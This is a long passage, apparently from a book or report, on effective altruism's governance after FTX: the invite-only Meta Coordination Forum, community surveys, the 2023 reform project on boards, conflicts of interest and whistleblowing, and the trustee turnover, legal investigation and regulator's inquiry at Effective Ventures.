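One reply was that CEA already interviewed or surveyed users for all its recent large projects. Herbert answered that filling in a form gives people less say than taking part in the conversation, and much less than a vote. Agarwalla's plan seems the most practical of these, since it requires no electorate and does not ask leaders to hold every discussion in public. It would also leave the final decisions with the people who already make them.

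Some readers cared more about how the attendees reasoned than about who they were. One suggested having attendees write down their views in advance, holding anonymous live votes, and bringing in a mediator for old quarrels. CEA replied that it had considered all of these and would use some, including memos written in advance. Another reader wanted attendees to record their positions, and how confident they were in them, before and after the event. This would have been especially valuable because it could have shown whether the forum changed anyone's mind or just made people feel closer.

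### The case for privacy

Leaders have good reasons to talk in private. A director is more likely to admit that a program is failing if a competitor's donors won't read about it. A funder can voice doubts about a project without damaging it in public. Attendees can also suggest an idea and drop it the same afternoon. Most professional communities allow such conversations, and effective altruists needed them more than usual in 2023, when any remark about FTX could become news.

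These are reasons to keep the discussions private. Readers argued two years in a row about the separate reasons for hiding who attended. Guy Raveh wrote in 2023 that nobody should direct important decisions "from the shadows", even if they preferred to. Others guessed that the 12 feared for their reputations after FTX, especially if they worked with governments or companies that were wary of the movement. Raveh answered that such people could choose not to attend.

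When CEA again withheld some attendees' names in 2024, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda defended the practice. He argued that people who want to influence effective altruism can do so over dinner, so barring them from one event would only inconvenience them. He also asked which recent scandal an attendee list would have prevented. Nobody named one, but one commenter offered a hypothetical case in which the movement promotes a lifestyle and it later emerges that the largest manufacturer in the related industry has been a guest at the movement's core events.

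Nanda was right that a guest list would not have exposed Bankman-Fried. But if, as he argued, most influence happens outside the forum, members have even more reason to want to know who has it, and the list is one of the few places where they can look. The trade-off, according to an organizer, is that some people with useful things to contribute would not come if CEA named them. CEA planned to explain the benefits of disclosure to future guests and let them decide whether to be named. A possible compromise, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to publish each unnamed guest's employer or field where that did not identify them. Readers could then at least have checked how guests were divided among causes.

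### Two surveys

Before the 2023 forum, CEA sent a long survey to 45 invitees, and 41 answered. It also invited readers of the announcement to fill in a shorter survey, which stayed open for about a week and drew 36 responses. The organizer who wrote up the results did not consider those 36 responses representative of the movement and wished he had publicized the shorter survey more.

Invitees and community respondents agreed more than the dispute about invitations would suggest. Many community respondents worried about Open Philanthropy's dominance, and three invitees listed overreliance on it as a possible mistake of the movement. When asked what to change after FTX, seven invitees mentioned stronger governance, more sources of money, protection for whistleblowers or less dependence on a few key people. Community respondents wanted an independent whistleblowing organization, and some asked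 for elections to certain leadership posts. Elections do not appear in the published summary of the invitees' answers. One invitee worried that the movement cared too much about what its members thought.

For one statement, CEA published averages from both surveys: that the movement should put more effort into building particular fields, such as AI safety, than into building effective altruism. On a scale where 7 meant strong agreement, invitees averaged 4.7 and community respondents 4.1. With so few answers, this may mean nothing. The standard error of the difference is

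√(1.4²/39 + 1.6²/34) ≈ 0.35

where 1.4 and 1.6 are the standard deviations and 39 and 34 the numbers of answers. The true gap could therefore lie anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.3. Even this calculation treats the community respondents as a random sample, when they were people who had read a post about a closed meeting and cared enough to reply.

The invitees' views on AI are more informative because almost all of them answered. On average, they thought 47 percent of the movement's resources should go to reducing existential risk from AI, and 14 percent to helping people alive today through work without that aim. They had answered quickly, and CEA cautioned that they were not experts in choosing among causes, though they held many of the jobs that involve such choices. They also agreed fairly strongly, at 5.7 out of 7, that AI safety should take in many more people from outside effective altruism.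 Several community respondents likewise wanted AI safety and effective altruism kept distinct, partly because they feared AI would crowd out everything else.

Invitees gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7 for how much they had changed their own behavior at work because of FTX, and 4.0 for how much the average attendee should change. On average, they thought they had already changed about as much as their colleagues should. Community respondents still wanted more from them, and gave an average rating of 5.1 to the statement that leaders and organizations should be more open.

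### What CEA published

CEA sent invitees a summary of the community's answers shortly before the event. Afterward it published long summaries of both surveys and a list of project ideas, and some attendees posted their memos. The public record was fuller than that of any earlier forum.

CEA had promised to publish a list of the projects that nobody at the forum had taken on, so that other people could start them. It later called this off, openly explaining that the earlier summaries had attracted little attention, that the team would have had to check with every project's owner, and that it was busy with another event. These are ordinary reasons, but the list would have been the most useful document for outsiders and would have done the most to counter the danger that attendees were dividing up the work among themselves. Outsiders could read the published suggestions but could not tell which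 ones somebody was already pursuing.

### The 2024 forum

CEA published *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024) in the same week as the event. It had narrowed the agenda to two themes, the movement's brand and its sources of funding, and chosen guests who could act on them. CEA again named 31 guests, this time out of 39, so the unnamed share fell from 28 percent to 21 percent.

The public lists for the two years share 14 names, so 17 people on the 2024 list had not been on the earlier one. Some of them may have attended anonymously in 2023, but one long-standing member was surprised never to have really dealt with perhaps a third to a half of those listed. The additions included Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities, which CEA had left out in 2019, and Patrick Gruban, who had spoken up for EA Germany in the previous year's argument. The list gave no job titles, so it does not show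 whether CEA had invited Gruban to represent national groups. No one attended as an elected delegate.

This is considerable turnover for a meeting that CEA had feared might entrench its guests. But Berger, Zabel, MacAskill and Robinson all returned. The people who controlled the largest budgets and ran CEA stayed while others changed, as one would expect if guests were invited because of their jobs. In that case, the forum could become more varied without any change in who made the final decisions about funding.

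The addition of Kelsey Piper drew a different objection. She was a journalist at Vox, which had published Carla Zoe Cremer's attack on the movement's leaders, and one reader thought a working reporter should keep more distance from the movement's strategy meetings. Another replied that she would be useful in a discussion of the brand. Both points are valid, and readers could at least see the conflict because she had agreed to appear on the list.

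CEA's *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024) reports that, of the attendees who answered its feedback survey, more than 90 percent said they understood the two themes better and 57 percent considered the event at least three times as valuable as their usual work. The concrete results were leads for new funding, plans for joint projects and more willingness to speak in public. One critic, who had spent years doing direct work, called the event an extended pep talk and asked why CEA had not consulted the community about the agenda. An organizer replied that not consulting the community was "a deliberate call", though perhaps the wrong one. The organizer explained that CEA's staff and the attendees already spent a lot of time with community members, and that having only two topics had helped them make progress.

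That defense is fair for a working meeting but weaker for one about the movement's brand, which belongs as much to the members who weren't there as to those who were. CEA had asked members for their views only a year earlier, so meeting without them was a step back.

Another reader wanted detailed reports like those of 2023. Attendees published several memos, mostly on charitable giving. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* followed in January 2025, after readers had asked for it, with 25 responses from attendees about funding and hiring. Rethink Priorities also sent a shorter version to other organizations in the movement but received only seven replies, so attendees were again much better documented than people who did not attend, as in 2023.

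### Memos without a guest list

| Year | Size | Names made public | Main public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 58 on the first invitation list | None, but 13 organizations | Survey of 33 invitees |
| 2023 | 43 expected | 31 | Announcement, two survey summaries, project ideas, memos |
| 2024 | 39 attended | 31 | Announcement, short summary, survey of 25 attendees, memos |
| 2025 | Not published | No list | Memos posted by their authors |

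The forum met again in 2025, but CEA seems not to have published an announcement or a guest list. The EA Forum's index of material about the meeting contains only the memos that attendees chose to post. Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), of Giving What We Can, described a network of more than 60 organizations that raise money for effective charities. Other memos were about AI, although CEA held a separate invite-only meeting, the Summit on Existential Security, for people working on existential risk.

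MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) grew out of one such memo. He wanted the movement to prepare society for AI as capable as people, including by working on neglected problems such as the welfare of AI systems and the use of AI to seize power. He complained that effective altruists had become preoccupied with public relations since FTX's collapse and had achieved little by it. A year earlier, the forum had made the movement's brand one of its two themes. He noted that much of the movement's best analysis took place in person, in private chat channels and in unpublished documents. He wanted experienced members to argue in public more often.

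Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours did the most to make the discussion public. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025) argued that people working on AI still needed effective altruism's habit of reconsidering its moral priorities, and she attached most of the substantive comments that attendees had written on her draft. She removed the commenters' names and left out a few comments she had no permission to share.

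Koehler's memo also shows how a forum memo can matter without a collective decision, since she wrote that her view was helping to shape the strategy of the 80,000 Hours web team. Once the memo was public, Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, attacked its premise. She argued that effective altruism's work on AI safety had become a recruiting program for the AI company Anthropic, and that recruiting more people into it would not make them think more flexibly. The anonymous attendee comments that Koehler reproduced were mostly sympathetic, and none was as hostile.

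There seems to be no public announcement, guest list or set of memos for 2026, so it is unclear to outsiders whether the forum met that year.

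## The 2023 project on organizational reform

By January 2023, effective altruists had proposed dozens of reforms, but few were detailed enough for an organization to accept or reject. A newcomer to the EA Forum complained that this vagueness let supporters gloss over the costs of a reform and let skeptics attack versions nobody had proposed. The same newcomer had urged small donors to fund work on power and transparency, and had worked out a budget for it.

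### A budget for better proposals

The newcomer wanted to pay people to write up roughly 12 reforms in 2,000 to 3,000 words each. The writers would estimate costs and benefits, name the organizations each reform applied to, and address the obvious obstacles. At 17 hours per reform and $60 an hour, the work would cost $12,240, or $15,300 with a margin for surprises. Forum users would then discuss about one proposal a week.

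Ordinary members would cover much of the cost, and ideally donors with no ties to powerful organizations would choose the topics. The newcomer offered about $350 and argued that skeptics should contribute too, because spelling out a plan to protect whistleblowers would make any flaws easier to see, and after the next scandal the movement could show that it had considered the idea fairly.

One reader suggested a contest in which organizations promised to carry out some of the winning entries. The newcomer thought organizations that made this promise would insist on picking the judges and exclude some subjects, but hoped they might at least promise to reply in writing to the most popular proposals. Nobody seems to have set up the fund, perhaps because members didn't care enough to pay for reform, or perhaps only because few of them noticed a first post by an unknown author.

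### What forum users voted for

Nathan Young, a frequent forum user, tried to find out which reforms had support. Young (2022), in *What specific changes should we as a community make*, had already planned to collect suggestions, poll members, research the popular ideas and poll again. In January 2023, the day after "Doing EA Better" appeared, he opened the thread *Possible Changes to EA*, where these entries scored highest:

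| Proposal | Score |
|---|---|
| Avoid apparent conflicts of interest more strictly, for example by having grant reviewers recuse themselves when a housemate applies | 62 |
| Let each forum user choose how the site weights votes | 51 |
| Engage more with academic fields such as disaster risk reduction | 51 |
| Set up a fund that uses quadratic funding | 43 |
| Put all of the movement's grants in one searchable database | 39 |

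None of these would have taken control of a large budget or a board away from the people who had it. Even the quadratic fund would have allocated only the money that donors chose to put into it.

The scores are a rough guide at best. They depended on the forum's weighted votes, and one commenter objected to using that system to judge its own fairness. Wording also mattered a great deal. A proposal that institutions "select for diversity" in hiring had a net agreement score of −21, while a proposal that organizations aim to be less politically and demographically alike had +27. A reader explained that the first seemed to require hiring some weaker candidates, whereas the second only stated a goal. If that explains the difference, the votes support the newcomer's complaint, because people agreed with the goal but opposed a measure that they thought would mean hiring weaker candidates.

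### Three people and two months of work

Julia Wise began sketching a more systematic effort in December 2022. She worked on CEA's community health team, which handles complaints about people in the movement, and sat on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In April 2023, *Seeking expertise to improve EA organizations* (Wise and Gooen 2023) announced a "task force" that would sort through the proposals and recommend the most promising ones. It would not examine what had gone wrong with FTX.

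Ozzie Gooen ran the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a research nonprofit, and volunteered about five hours a week. The third member, Sam Donald, was a strategy fellow at Open Philanthropy. *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald 2023) reports that Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries, including board members, current and former heads of EA organizations, and specialists in whistleblowing. She also read and cataloged nearly every forum post and comment about reform from the previous year. Donald compiled a separate list for Open Philanthropy, and about a dozen other people discussed drafts in a private chat group. The project took roughly two person-months of work, most of it by Wise.

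After the three gave their affiliations in *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* (2023), a commenter asked why a member of the community health team was leading a review that might need to consider replacing that team. The commenter also feared that the name "task force" would give people a false sense that somebody was handling reform. Another reader complained of a pattern in which people connected with CEA seemed to claim a job, everyone else backed off, and then nothing happened.

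Gooen replied that the project consisted of Wise talking to people for a few months while he and Donald helped guide it. No senior figures had commissioned it or were overseeing it. The three dropped "task force" that month and later called the name a mistake. Wise agreed that she was the wrong person to evaluate her own team and said separate investigations were doing that. The new name was more accurate, but two of the three still worked on the project as employees of CEA and Open Philanthropy, so other would-be reformers could easily have mistaken it for the official effort.

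### Boards, grants and complaints

The results appeared on 9 November 2023. The advice for boards included fixed terms, after which a member could be reappointed but would not stay by default. It also explained the risks of letting one person hold several roles. People hesitate to criticize someone who could affect their chances of a job or grant in several places, and a scandal at one organization may force its board members to recuse themselves elsewhere, as had just happened at Effective Ventures.

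The people Wise consulted did not all agree about priorities. She also collected advice from about eight people who had seen an organization's leadership go badly wrong. One thought boards should worry much less about conflicts of interest and more about competence. Another described a leader who settled important questions in informal conversations and then had the board approve the result. More independent board members might not have stopped that leader, because they could have been just as passive.

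Organizations also had difficulty finding independent board members. They said they wanted people from outside the usual circle, but outsiders were less willing to give their time to groups that mainly served effective altruists. Rethink Priorities had begun paying its board members, which is legal but uncommon in the United States, and Gooen wanted more American organizations to consider it.

*COI policies for grantmakers* (Wise, 2023) dealt with conflicts of interest that ordinary workplace rules don't cover. Those rules might address giving a contract to a brother's company, but not being in a group of friends who all know that one of them can award grants. Wise recommended that grantmakers, including volunteers and regranters, not date anyone they had funded unless time had passed and their roles had changed. If a conflict developed after a grant, someone else should handle the grantee's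 future applications, and the grantee should know this. The aim was to keep people from starting or staying in a relationship for the sake of funding.

Wise was more lenient about housemates than the forum's voters. She suggested that grantmakers disclose such ties but not be required to recuse themselves. An earlier draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants through EA Funds, also relied mainly on disclosure. In *Request for Feedback*, the fund proposed full recusal for relatively few conflicts, such as a current or recent romantic relationship. The argument for leniency is that people often know most about projects run by those close to them.

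A 2017 grant shows why disclosure may not be enough. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister. Six years later, a participant in Young's thread cited the grant, without calling it improper, and argued that avoiding even the appearance of a conflict would spare everyone from judging how suspicious each case was. Wise herself mentioned a compromise in which conflicted grantmakers share what they know but don't vote on the grant. That would keep most of the benefit of their knowledge, so the voters seem to have had the better case.

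The third subject was how to report wrongdoing. Wise (2023), in *Resource on whistleblowing and other ways of escalating concerns*, recommended that every organization promise its staff in writing not to punish good-faith reports to managers or the authorities. One of the people who had worked under a bad leader told her that their organization had such a policy, but that it was hard to use because the leader controlled the process. Wise therefore listed places to report problems outside the chain of command, including the board, the organization's funders, regulators and journalists. She also suggested 80,000 Hours, which sometimes leaves employers off its job board after hearing concerns about them.

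As Wise understood the law, it did not protect people who reported on an organization they didn't work for, and it generally did not protect a whistleblower's reputation or chances of getting grants. Both gaps would have affected a charity employee who, before FTX collapsed, had heard complaints about Sam Bankman-Fried from his former staff. The employee would have been reporting on another organization, and the most likely penalty was losing future funding or friends. Wise considered paying whistleblowers, as the US government does in some cases of financial fraud, but was unsure how anyone would decide who qualified when the harm was not a financial crime. She did not try to cover harmful practices at AI companies.

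### The larger jobs

The project also published Wise and Gooen's list of further projects, which recorded what the three had been considering in July 2023. Wise sorted the ideas by how much good they would do if they went well. She put advice on board composition in the lowest group and publicizing whistleblowing resources in the middle one. The highest group included a team to investigate serious misconduct, staff to watch for risks across organizations, and more fundraising from new donors. Her team had finished some of the smaller projects and left the larger ones to anyone with the time and money.

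The investigation team would have come closest to filling the gap that FTX exposed. It might have vetted donors whose money came from a source that was "not obviously shady but could be". Wise and Gooen didn't know how the team would make anyone cooperate, and wondered whether organizations could refuse to work with those that rejected an investigation. They also proposed an alternative to Wise's own team for complaints about the leaders of EV or Open Philanthropy, because "people shouldn't expect a team to correctly police its own bosses". Several similar efforts had failed after the people running them burned out or made decisions that others thought were bad.

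Some of the ideas would have concentrated power. An "EA COO", or chief operating officer, would have tried to improve management across many organizations and helped find their directors and board members. Wise and Gooen warned that such a person could easily end up "either powerless, or tyrannical". They left open how centralized the movement should be. Wise's ranking of the ideas included neither elections nor collective grantmaking.

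The project's advice for boards came closest to addressing the dispute over power. Wise and Gooen considered dependence on Open Philanthropy a greater risk than having a funder's employee as a trustee, because a dominant funder could force out a director even without a seat on the board. They wanted organizations to find more donors but treated dependence on one funder as beyond the scope of advice on running a board. A charity could follow all their recommendations about terms, recusal and complaints and still depend on the same funder.

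### Signs of adoption

The project had no authority to require changes, and its June update promised "recommendations, not requirements". It privately advised two large organizations on board membership. Both were already reviewing their boards, so even if they later made the changes Wise and Gooen had advised, it would be hard to tell whether the project had made a difference.

Wise and colleagues reported that, for many of the ideas, some thoughtful people expected good results and others expected harm. The changes that seemed more clearly beneficial, such as a wider range of donors, were harder to bring about. These findings are a fair reason for caution, but they came from interviews with a group that included current leaders, who had more to lose from some reforms than other members did.

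No public follow-up seems to have counted how many organizations adopted the advice. CEA still lists the documents among its writing and resources, but this does not show that anyone uses them. In a later forum discussion, Wise rejected the claim that the movement's organizations had no whistleblowing systems and said that many had written policies, but she did not say how many had adopted them because of her work. The community health team lowered its threshold for treating a personal tie as a conflict of interest and made it easier to hand a case to a colleague, but these changes apparently came from a review of how it had handled a particular case.

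### Trust in the leadership

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* (2023) reports the views of 1,312 members of the movement, surveyed in December 2022, weeks after FTX failed. Thirty-one percent said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leadership, and 48 percent said the crisis had given them concerns about the leaders of organizations such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Only 25 percent had new concerns about effective altruism's principles. Most still trusted each of the three organizations, though they trusted CEA the least.

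Among respondents, 39 percent thought the community should look very different as a result of the FTX collapse, and 42 percent disagreed. Those who gave higher priority to long-term causes, including AI risk, had fewer concerns and were less likely to want big changes. The most involved members worried more about the leaders than less involved members did. Rethink Priorities cautioned that angry members might have been especially keen to answer the survey, or might already have left the community.

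A smaller survey of 398 people began in December 2023, a month after Wise and her colleagues published their results. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) found in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* that 46 percent wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, while 26 percent disagreed. Members' trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy was slightly lower than a year earlier, despite the discussion about reform in between. Many respondents may never have heard of the project, and a month was too short for its advice to take effect, so these results don't show that it failed.

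In the same survey, 41 percent agreed that effective altruism had "a vacuum of leadership", and 22 percent disagreed. The movement's critics complained that a few people had too much power. Both views fit William MacAskill's picture of a movement with a dominant funder and no headquarters. Spreading the money among more donors would make power less concentrated but could worsen the lack of leadership.

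## New boards and investigations at Effective Ventures

Unlike the 2023 reform project, which could only give advice, Effective Ventures (EV) could change its own governance, and FTX's bankruptcy left it little choice. Within two years it had hired its first chief executives, replaced every trustee, tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and paid for an investigation that it kept mostly private. One trustee, Rebecca Kagan, resigned over how the boards and the movement's leaders had acted before and after the collapse, and later called for a public inquiry.

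### The first chief executives

Until the collapse, the directors of all the projects reported directly to EV's volunteer trustees. Zach Robinson, who later ran the American charity, thought the trustees had worked more hours than most charity trustees but had too little time for each project. The boards had no policy for cases where one project took a risk that endangered the others. Robinson understood that the boards had begun to discuss reforms before November 2022 but had carried out few of them.

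In mid-November the British board made Howie Lempel, the head of 80,000 Hours, its interim chief executive. The American board gave Robinson the same job in January. Both had worked at Open Philanthropy, Lempel as its first program officer for global catastrophic risks and Robinson as chief of staff. Cotton-Barratt and Kagan (2023) announced both appointments on 30 January in *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF* and conceded that EV should have told people about Lempel much sooner. One reader commented that listed companies usually report a new chief executive immediately.

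The two executives handled whatever affected a whole charity, such as lawsuits, shared finances and public statements about FTX. Project directors still ran their own projects and, for most purposes, reported to the boards. EV first responded to the crisis by centralizing. By Robinson's count, the number of main decision-makers fell from seven trustees to two executives. EV also began to coordinate its projects' legal, financial and communications strategies much more than before.

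A reader asked whether the arrangement would make the projects too cautious. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the British trustees, replied that some extra caution could be healthy, because a small separate charity can risk causing damage it could never pay for. But he thought people might become too anxious about harming other projects in the same charity.

### How both boards turned over

When FTX failed, seven people held the eight seats on EV's two boards, as Nick Beckstead sat on both. The other American trustees were Kagan and Nicole Ross, who led CEA's community health team. All seven had left by October 2024. Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)*, an entry in the official company register, lists the exact dates for the British board.

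| Date | Board | Who left, and the stated reason | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2023 | UK | Owen Cotton-Barratt, after reports of sexual misconduct | Nobody |
| April 2023 | US | Rebecca Kagan, over the boards' strategy | Zach Robinson, formerly of Open Philanthropy; Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy |
| 23 May 2023 | UK | Nobody | Lincoln Quirk, co-founder of the payments company Wave |
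| 23 August 2023 | Both | Nick Beckstead, because of his recusals | Nobody |
| 21 September 2023 | UK | William MacAskill, because of his recusals | Nobody |
| 1 February 2024 | US | Nobody | Anna Weldon of Open Philanthropy |
| 9 February 2024 | UK | Nobody | Eli Rose, from the US board; Johnstuart Winchell, who ran a free advertising service for charities |
| March 2024 | UK | Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel, who had wanted to leave a year earlier; Winchell, to join the US board | Patrick Gruban, co-director of EA Germany |
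| By October 2024 | US | Nicole Ross, who had also wanted to leave earlier | |

EV did not describe any of these departures as a penalty for misjudging Sam Bankman-Fried, though some members had wanted people removed for that reason. In *Should EVF consider appointing new board members*, one argued that boards should normally replace people after a massive miscalculation, and that this should start with Beckstead and MacAskill. Another replied that it was not yet clear whether the two had made such a miscalculation.

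Beckstead and MacAskill had stayed out of FTX matters since November 2022. *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* says this kept Beckstead out of many other decisions too, because so much of EV's business now depended on the consequences of the collapse. A commenter could not understand why Beckstead had taken nine months to act on a problem that had existed from the first week. MacAskill had planned to stay until EV found new trustees, but recruitment took longer than expected.

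The delay mattered more than the size of the boards suggested. After Cotton-Barratt left in February 2023, the British charity had four trustees, but Beckstead and MacAskill could not take part in decisions about FTX. McCauley and Zabel were the only trustees who could make those decisions for more than three months, until Quirk joined. Earlier resignations by Beckstead and MacAskill would not have added any votes, but they would have made it obvious how few trustees were left and how urgently EV needed new ones.

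### The newcomers' ties to the main funder

The American board drew the sharpest criticism. *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* (Robinson, Ross and Beckstead, 2023) announced the changes of April 2023, and a commenter noticed that all four trustees were current or former employees of Open Philanthropy. The commenter called this "a conflict of interest nightmare" for a charity that was supposed to balance the interests of the whole movement. Another reader added that many trustees on both boards clearly favored longtermist causes and none clearly favored helping people alive today. Robinson and Ross also worked for EV, so they would have to withdraw from some votes about their employer.

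Other readers were more forgiving. One thought the American board had been far too small for a crisis, and that it was reasonable to add two people quickly and search more widely later. That fairly defends the April appointments, but the later ones followed a similar pattern. Of the six people who joined either board between April 2023 and March 2024, three (Robinson, Rose and Weldon) had worked at Open Philanthropy. Rose helped fund the longtermist part of the movement there, and Weldon later became CEA's chief operating officer. According to Effective Ventures, the American trustees in early 2024 were Robinson, Ross, Weldon and Winchell, so three of the four had worked at Open Philanthropy.

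The British board changed more. At least two of its five trustees in November 2022, Beckstead and Zabel, had worked for Open Philanthropy, and by April 2024 only one of three had. The clearest case of EV giving a critic a share of its authority was Patrick Gruban, who had publicly criticized the boards of EV and other effective altruist organizations the year before. In *Patrick Gruban has joined the EV UK board*, he said his criticism made him particularly keen to serve, and the announcement urged readers to contact him about anything the board might be missing.

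The executives came from the same circle. Rob Gledhill of CEA took over from Lempel in Britain. In February 2024, Robinson became chief executive of CEA while remaining chief executive and a trustee of EV's American charity, which supervised CEA as one of its projects. Robinson acknowledged that ideally two people would hold the jobs, but said a long search had found nobody suitable. He planned to disclose conflicts to the board and recuse himself where appropriate, for example from decisions about CEA's separation from EV.

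### How EV chose and supervised trustees

EV had tried to recruit trustees more widely. In April 2023, three days after the new American trustees were announced, *Apply or nominate someone to join the boards of Effective Ventures Foundation* (Robinson, 2023) invited anyone to apply or suggest a candidate. It sought people of proven integrity who understood effective altruism or longtermism and had experience in law, accounting, finance, risk management or running a large organization. The work was unpaid and would take two to three hours a week, more in an emergency. Divided among a dozen projects, that comes to 10 to 15 minutes each per week, which helps explain why trustees had struggled to supervise them.

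Nathan Young, the forum user who had polled members on reforms, asked how much say the community should have. He thought members best understood what belonging to the community was like, but that elites usually made better decisions than the median voter. Another commenter asked how many elites Young could name who had made the right decisions for a larger group, and called wider boards a minimal step.

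EV approached its next trustee, Lincoln Quirk, directly rather than finding him through the open call, according to *Lincoln Quirk has joined the EV UK board*. In September 2023 an American trustee said in *What's happening with the EVF trustee recruitment* that the search was "a bit on the backburner" while the boards settled strategic questions and were short of staff time. It is unclear whether any later trustee came through the call. Several people said it was hard to make the work attractive. For months the boards met for an hour twice a week, on top of their other duties, and British charities can rarely pay trustees.

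Robinson said EV now gave more weight to operational experience and less to philosophy and familiarity with the movement. It also made integrity an explicit requirement. EV interviewed candidates and had them declare possible conflicts of interest and list anything in their past that might cause a controversy. It called the references they suggested, as well as other people it found who had worked with them. It reviewed their social media and consulted CEA's community health team. Finally, it gave the directors of its projects a chance to object to the finalists.

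This check was far more thorough than any EV had made before, but its last two steps let people vet their own future overseers. Directors might reveal something about a future trustee that the references left out, but they could also object to someone who would be a demanding supervisor. CEA's community health team was likewise vetting people who would oversee CEA. As far as Robinson's account shows, neither the directors nor the team had a formal veto, so the risk depended on how seriously the boards took objections made without evidence.

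Members also disagreed about the emphasis on experience. One commenter had made a spreadsheet of EV's major problems and whether outside experts had helped with them. They hoped to show that EV should hire more such experts, but found about as many cases in which people from the movement had done better. Another reader replied that experts brought in after a problem develops are at a disadvantage, so the comparison was weak evidence about hiring them earlier. Robinson thought the need for outside experience varied by job, since a charity should not invent its own accounting, but somebody choosing among causes needs to share its values.

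The rules on conflicts of interest changed most in daily practice. New trustees had to disclose investments, gifts, hospitality and close relationships with people at EV or related organizations. The boards asked about conflicts at every vote and sent yearly reminders. In early 2023 the British charity wrote down which powers belonged to the board, the chief executive and each project director. A trustee who had served before the collapse told Robinson that colleagues now felt freer to suggest that someone withdraw from a decision.

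Robinson worried slightly that trustees had begun to recuse themselves too often, which can be a serious problem on a small board. If each trustee independently has a 20 percent chance of a conflict on any given question, the chance that no more than one person is left to decide is about 10 percent on a board of three and less than 1 percent on a board of five. In practice the risk is greater, because people from the same circle tend to have the same conflicts. Robinson considered both boards too small for an organization that planned to carry on.

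EV also started checking the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000, and kept a list of people whose money it would refuse. As a result, at least one project decided not to approach a donor. But Robinson doubted that the checks would have caught FTX. The software EV used relied mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, and Bankman-Fried had faced no charges while he was donating.

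### The Mintz investigation

Shortly after FTX collapsed, EV hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. EV's leaders did not yet know what had happened at FTX or whether anyone at EV had been involved. They wanted to prepare for legal claims, show the British regulator that they were acting, and find out whether anybody should lose a position of influence.

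Jason Halperin, a former federal prosecutor, led the investigation. His team interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of documents. The investigation ended in September 2023. Its main result, which Robinson announced that December in *EV updates: FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023), was that Mintz had found no evidence that any trustee, employee or project leader at EV knew of the fraud. Halperin (2023) confirmed this on the EA Forum the next day. He added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, who had pleaded guilty, testified at the trial that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

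The testimony makes the finding hard to doubt, because the three witnesses were cooperating with prosecutors and had no obvious reason to protect a charity. But people could have had reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried without knowing about his crime. Time reported that former colleagues had repeatedly told MacAskill and Beckstead in 2018 that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy. MacAskill has said the complaints he heard were about poor management and an excessive appetite for risk. According to the New Yorker, somebody warned a private chat group of the movement's leaders in July 2022 that the government was investigating Bankman-Fried. MacAskill said he did not recall seeing the message.

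EV did not publish a report, so the public could not learn what, if anything, Mintz had found out about such warnings. EV said a report could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive its legal privilege. The investigation and related work cost EV more than $750,000 in legal fees, not counting staff time.

It is also unclear how much Mintz examined. Kagan, who was a trustee when the work began, called its scope narrow and said it mainly concerned EV's legal exposure. Rob Bensinger, a forum user who had criticized the investigation on the same grounds, later thought he might have exaggerated. He came to believe Mintz had covered somewhat more, possibly including EV's conflict-of-interest policies, but could not be sure because EV had not published the investigation's terms.

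### What the regulator found

EV's British charity reported the bankruptcy to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, and the Commission opened a formal inquiry a month later. It used its legal powers several times to obtain documents from the trustees and others. In its May 2024 report, the Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently to protect the charity's money. They had set the FTX funds aside and obtained National Crime Agency clearance, which protects people from prosecution for handling money they suspect is criminal. They later returned the funds in a settlement that did not involve the Commission.

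The criticism was about how EV had worked before the crisis. Its procedures for conflicts of interest were weak, staff did not always follow its financial rules, and nobody reviewed those rules regularly as the charity's income grew. It had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The regulator accepted that the trustees had since strengthened the finance and legal teams. According to Robinson, EV made the improvements listed in the report on its own initiative.

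During the inquiry, the trustees also disclosed that Cotton-Barratt had resigned over a reported incident of sexual misconduct from before he joined the board. CEA's community health team had known about the incident but had not told the trustees. In *EV UK board statement on Owen's resignation*, Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues promised an outside investigation of his behavior and the team's response, and the two charities hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. An outside firm was a sensible choice because Ross, who led the team under review, was also an American trustee. The Charity Commission considered the incident serious but isolated. It found that EV's revised safeguarding policies mostly followed its guidance but could be stronger, and it gave the trustees formal advice in January 2024.

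The Charity Commission's conclusions are reassuring about the trustees' conduct after November 2022, but less informative about the questions that troubled most members of the movement. The Commission examines whether trustees meet their duties under the law of England and Wales. It had no reason to decide whether effective altruism had promoted Bankman-Fried too eagerly, and it did not supervise EV's American charity, CEA's American staff or Open Philanthropy.

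### The cost of silence

Many of the people who knew most said almost nothing publicly while the lawyers worked. In November and December 2022, anyone at EV needed central approval to speak publicly about FTX. EV relaxed the rule slightly in late December. From February 2023, staff needed approval only to discuss EV's legal structure or its relationship with FTX, and EV gave them some wording they could use without approval.

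EV's lawyers had strongly advised the policy. The people winding up FTX were looking for money to recover, and a careless remark by one employee could have harmed every project. Even a simple question, such as how much FTX money EV had, took time to answer because the funds had come through several entities and some had never arrived. Legal privilege, which keeps conversations with a lawyer out of court, also made communication harder. The British and American rules differ, so sharing advice between the two charities could have weakened the protection for both.

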